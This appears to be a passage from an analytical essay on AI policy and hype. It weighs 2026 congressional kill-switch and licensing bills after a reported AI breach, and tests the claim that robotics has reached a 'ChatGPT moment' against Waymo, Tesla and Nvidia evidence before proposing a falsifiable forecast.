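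Congress offers a better test, and Ted Lieu's proposals there show how much has changed. In January 2023 his ChatGPT-written resolution expressed general support for paying attention to AI, although he called for a regulatory agency in a newspaper article the same month. On 23 July 2026 he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) attributes the bill to the breach.

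The timing alone is weak evidence that the breach prompted the bill, since two days is very little time to write one and find a co-sponsor from the other party. The bill's text also fits the breach poorly. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. More likely, the idea already existed and the breach drew attention to it.

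Other members of Congress did respond to the incident in September, when senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the Republican senator's bill alongside a safety bill from Josh Hawley and a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, with no timetable for a vote on any of them. In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

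The Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, and observers disagree about how much AI contributed. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. This seems to support The Information's account, but the question combined two issues, and voters may call an issue major without having changed their vote because of it. Local voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 measures about data centers, which suggests that many were thinking more about the data centers themselves than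 about rogue AI.

The elections clearly changed the balance of votes in Congress. Hashim expects a strong bill to pass in early 2027, though it would still need the president's signature. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. None would override stronger state laws, although another of the three, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding many new duties when she and a Republican colleague first introduced it.

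Leong was therefore right that the window had opened. Licensing, which Altman suggested to a subcommittee in 2023, is now the main idea in a Senate bill. It is much less clear that the Hugging Face breach opened the window, because more AI incidents and whistleblower accounts followed during the summer, and the Democrats' majorities would have changed the prospects of any AI bill. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. It could also pass a law that is too weak. In October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked draft Anthropic was showing to lawmakers was too weak and could forestall stronger rules later.

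### A market, a race or a danger

The name people give a moment in AI also suggests how to respond to it. Huang's "iPhone moment" implies a market to win, so the sensible response is to build, buy and adopt. In January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. That name implies a race, which favours research spending and export controls. Safety advocates prefer "warning shot", meaning an AI failure serious enough to frighten people but not to ruin them. It implies a danger, which favours testing and powers to shut systems down. Often any of these names could fit the same event. DeepSeek's release could also have been called an iPhone moment, because the company gave its model away for anyone to build on.

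*How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, by Boine, uses case studies, including one about Sputnik, to argue that such stories are among the central drivers of AI law. Case studies can show that policymakers tell a story, but showing that they would have acted differently without it is much harder. No study appears to have tested whether calling something an iPhone moment, a Sputnik moment or a warning shot changed a vote, a budget or a law. The closest evidence is Schiff's finding that only the public's economic talk influenced Congress. This might mean that market language has more influence, but he studied broad themes rather than slogans.

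The order of events in 2025 also does not support the label "Sputnik moment". Trump had revoked the executive order on AI six days before Andreessen used the phrase. In January 2011, President Barack Obama had told Congress that this was "our generation's Sputnik moment" and asked for more research funding. That August, Congress capped the part of the budget that pays for most federal research.

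## What does "a ChatGPT moment for robotics" claim, and has it happened?

By early 2024 people were announcing ChatGPT moments in one field after another. That April Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, collected examples from robotics, self-driving cars, music and video. Some people asked whether robotics was about to have its ChatGPT moment, or whether Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, had already delivered it. Others called Suno and its rival Udio "a ChatGPT for music", and described Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as another ChatGPT moment for AI as a whole.

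Romero thought people used the phrase mainly because it gets clicks. Readers like new things that resemble something they know, and few had heard of Udio. He then asked whether the phrase could still be accurate, either because public interest in the field was about to surge (the attention reading) or because the technology was reaching a comparable milestone (the technical reading). He found negligible public interest in all four fields. He also doubted that any of them was as mature as language models had been in late 2022, and added that even those had not seemed ready.

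A prediction of a ChatGPT moment for robotics can hardly be wrong if it doesn't specify whether it means a technical advance or a surge of public attention. It could be counted as true if a laboratory's robot learned to fold any shirt and nobody outside the field noticed, or if millions of people watched a video of a robot that dances but can do nothing useful. If neither has happened, the person who made the prediction can say the moment is still coming, because the phrase sets no date. Critics can't object that a robot is only slightly better than the last one either, because ChatGPT was also only a modest technical advance.

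### Around the corner, here, and a few years ago

Jensen Huang has used the phrase about robots more prominently than anyone else, and he has repeatedly changed the date he gives for it. *NVIDIA announces new robotics products at GTC 2024* (Oitzman, 2024) reports that Nvidia was promoting humanoid robots by March 2024, when Huang ended a keynote in front of life-size images of them. On 6 January 2025 he told the CES trade show in Las Vegas, "The ChatGPT moment for general robotics is just around the corner." Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO* (2025) also quotes his next sentence, in which he expected surprising breakthroughs "in the next several years".

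At the next CES, on 5 January 2026, Huang gave two different answers. In a press release (Nvidia, 2026), he said that the ChatGPT moment for robotics "is here". On stage, he said that the moment for physical AI, Nvidia's name for AI that acts in the physical world, was "nearly here". Fortune noted the difference at the time. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) also quotes him describing the moment as "when machines begin to understand, reason and act in the real world". This is the closest he came to a definition. It favours the technical reading, but "begin to" makes it very easy to satisfy, since research robots had been doing all three things clumsily for years.

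In March, Huang made a narrower claim in his GTC keynote. "The ChatGPT moment of self-driving cars has arrived," he said, according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026). His reason was that "we now know we could successfully, autonomously drive cars." The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *英伟达差点破产后，黄仁勋悟出了创业最重要的一课* that in July Huang told start-up founders that robotics had already had its ChatGPT moment a few years earlier, when Nvidia first generated a video of a hand picking up a glass. He reasoned that a model that could generate moving fingers on a screen should also be able to move a robot's fingers.

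In January 2025, Huang said the moment was just around the corner. In July 2026, he said it had happened "a few years" earlier, which almost certainly means before January 2025. The two statements are consistent only if "moment" meant a coming breakthrough in the first and an insight that only Nvidia's staff witnessed in the second. Such an insight has very little in common with the public shock that gave the phrase its force.

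Nvidia sells the computers that other companies use to develop robots, and an analyst told Goldman (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang debuts new AI platform*, that "Nvidia wins no matter what". Still, its sales are better evidence than the "ChatGPT moment" slogan. According to 虎嗅's *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？* (2026), Huang said in October that physical AI had brought in $5 billion the year before last, more than $10 billion last year and $10 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly doubling each year. But these figures measure how much companies are spending on robots and self-driving cars, and they would look the same for a while even if the machines turned out badly.

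### Has use surged?

Driverless taxis are the fairest comparison with ChatGPT's first two months, because the public can try them at any time in the cities that have them. Fortune reported in November 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*) that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was giving more than half a million rides a week, or a little over 70,000 a day. Two months after its launch, ChatGPT had about five million visits a day even on the lower of the two published accounts, or about 70 times as many. Waymo had also had much longer to grow, since it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

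No one should expect as many taxi rides as visits to a web page, because a ride costs money and occupies a car, while a visit is free and takes seconds. Half a million rides a week is a large business, but it is the result of six years of steady growth rather than the sudden change that "moment" implies.

General-purpose robots, which can do many different jobs, are much further behind. Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, reports that Skild AI, a $14 billion company that makes software for robots, has hundreds of robots running in factories. Its co-founder, Abhinav Gupta, considers the ChatGPT moment real but expects it to arrive one deployment at a time. This is a sensible business plan, but as a prediction about public attention it is close to a contradiction, because ChatGPT attracted many users at once.

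Tesla has the largest plans. Analysts at Kaiyuan Securities expected that its suppliers could provide parts for 2,000 to 2,500 Optimus humanoids a week by the end of October, and they forecast about 100,000 robots in 2027, according to 财联社's *物理AI进入爆发前夜？* (2026). At 2,500 a week, Tesla would need almost eight years to build its first million. Other companies can't buy Optimus yet. Elon Musk said in October that Tesla would deliver it to them only after solving problems with the robot's AI, mechanical design, reliability and working life, which he expected to take until the end of 2027.

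In a piece published in The Irish Times as *Don’t hold your breath for robots’ ChatGPT moment* (2026), a Financial Times columnist used UBS's estimate of 100 million ChatGPT users in two months as the standard and concluded that, if Huang meant adoption on that scale, "we have much longer to wait". Nothing in the eleven months since has contradicted this.

### Has the technology reached a milestone?

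The best prediction on the technical reading also came from Nvidia. In 2024 Jim Fan, who co-leads its research on AI for robots, said on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Jim Fan on Nvidia's Embodied AI Lab* that he hoped for a "GPT-3 moment" in two to three years. Most of the public had ignored GPT-3, so Fan was predicting only a research breakthrough. He said that robots would take longer to reach a mass market, because they must also be affordable and safe, and that he found it harder to predict when that would happen.

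Fan also said that a robot model would count if it could carry the idea of a verb such as "open" over from one object to another in its own movements. Opening a door takes different movements from opening a window, a bottle or a phone, and people know what to do in each case without being told. No robot model could do this in 2024.

He explained the difficulty by dividing a robot's control into two systems. One plans and reasons, and might make a decision once a second. The other moves the limbs, and might adjust them a thousand times a second. Language models were already good at planning in 2024. Movement was the hard part, mainly for lack of data. ChatGPT's developers could draw on text that people had already put online, but the signals that drive a robot's motors aren't available there. Videos of people show movements but don't contain those signals. Simulations supply them, but the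 simulated world never quite matches the real one. Recordings from real robots do match it, but a human operator has to steer the robot, so each robot can produce at most 24 hours of data a day.

Some later results favour Huang and Fan. In April 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their model's training data, although the robots sometimes failed. 财联社 reports that by October 2026 analysts at CITIC Securities credited GPT-6 and Gemini 4 with progress in robot planning, spatial perception and turning real scenes into simulations. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said the same month that since GPT-6 he could see signs of a breakthrough in physical AI, probably within one to three years.

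Wang still placed the ChatGPT moment in the future. He said the main obstacle was matching an AI model's inputs and outputs to a real robot, which is the connection between Fan's two systems. The progress CITIC described is mostly on the planning side, so it doesn't show that Fan's milestone has been reached. Wang and Musk both sell robots and would profit from announcing that the moment had come, so they are more believable when they say the central problems are unsolved than a supplier who says the opposite. The Financial Times columnist also mentioned Huang's prediction that humanoids would reach human-level capabilities in 2026, which looks wrong with less than four weeks of the year left.

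Huang does have a good case for self-driving cars. An analysis of more than 270 million driverless Waymo miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the distance alone shows that cars can drive themselves. March 2026 is a late date for that breakthrough, though, since Waymo had by then been carrying passengers without a driver for more than five years. Nvidia and a partner did not plan to test a robotaxi service until 2027.

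### Why robots spread differently

ChatGPT spread through a free web page to people who already owned the hardware. A company that wants robots usually has to plan for, pay for and install them before it learns whether they are worth having. The columnist's example was Kroger, an American supermarket chain with eight robotic warehouses that pick customers' orders. In November 2025 Kroger announced that it would close three of them and rely more on Instacart and DoorDash, whose gig workers do the shopping by hand. Tom Andersson, who studies warehouse automation at the research firm STIQ, said such projects can take three years to plan and need a minimum volume of orders to make money. The same technology seems to do better in Britain, where customers live closer together, so Kroger's robots could have worked properly and still been a bad investment.

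As Huang argued in January 2025, humanoids could avoid some of this because a factory can try a few of them in a building designed for people. Battery life is still a problem, at least for robots that walk. Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, runs for about 90 minutes before it has to recharge, while warehouse staff commonly work ten-hour shifts.

A robot's mistakes can also do more harm than a chatbot's. A humanoid that malfunctions can injure a worker beside it, which is worse than the embarrassment a company may suffer when its chatbot invents a figure. OpenAI could release a chatbot that was often wrong and learn from how people used it, but a robot maker that did the same would be testing an unreliable machine around people it could injure.

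That is one reason regulators get involved earlier than they did with ChatGPT, which no authority had to approve before a million people used it. It is also one reason a good average record may not satisfy them. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, but it stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets.

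The technology may be advancing quickly even though deployment is slow. Fan said that simulators can run up to 10,000 times faster than real time, so a company with enough processors can produce practice data far faster than any group of human operators. Wang also expects each new general model to speed up the development of robot models. Once robots are in place, their makers can improve them with a download. ChatGPT could spread so fast only because the industry had spent decades selling people computers and phones. If Tesla and its rivals put several hundred thousand robots into factories over the next few years, a much better model could reach all of them in a week. That could fairly be called a ChatGPT moment, but it would come at the end of a long period of building, and Huang announced the moment near the start.

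### From a slogan to a forecast

Fan's example can be turned into a forecast that could fail:

- **Measure:** how many of 50 objects a robot opens at the first attempt when a person says only "open this". Independent testers choose the objects, such as doors, windows, jars and parcels, in homes that are new to the robot. One model has to handle all of them, with no human steering.
- **Threshold:** 45 of the 50, with nothing broken and nobody hurt.
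- **Date:** the testers publish the result by 31 December 2027, the end of Fan's three years.

Fifty objects are enough to distinguish a good robot from a fairly good one, because a robot with a long-run success rate of 80% would succeed with at least 45 of them only about once in twenty tests. If nobody publishes a result by the deadline, the forecast counts as wrong. Otherwise, companies could keep it from being proved wrong by never running the test.

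A forecaster should also give a probability. Anyone who believes the moment was "here" in January 2026 should give one close to 100%. Wang's range of one to three years implies a much lower probability, because the deadline comes only about 14 months after his speech.

The attention reading needs a separate forecast, such as that a million people will use a general-purpose robot at least once a month by the end of 2027. That is a hundredth of the audience UBS estimated for ChatGPT after two months. If Tesla builds the 100,000 robots Kaiyuan expects and no other company contributes, each robot will need ten regular users to reach a million.
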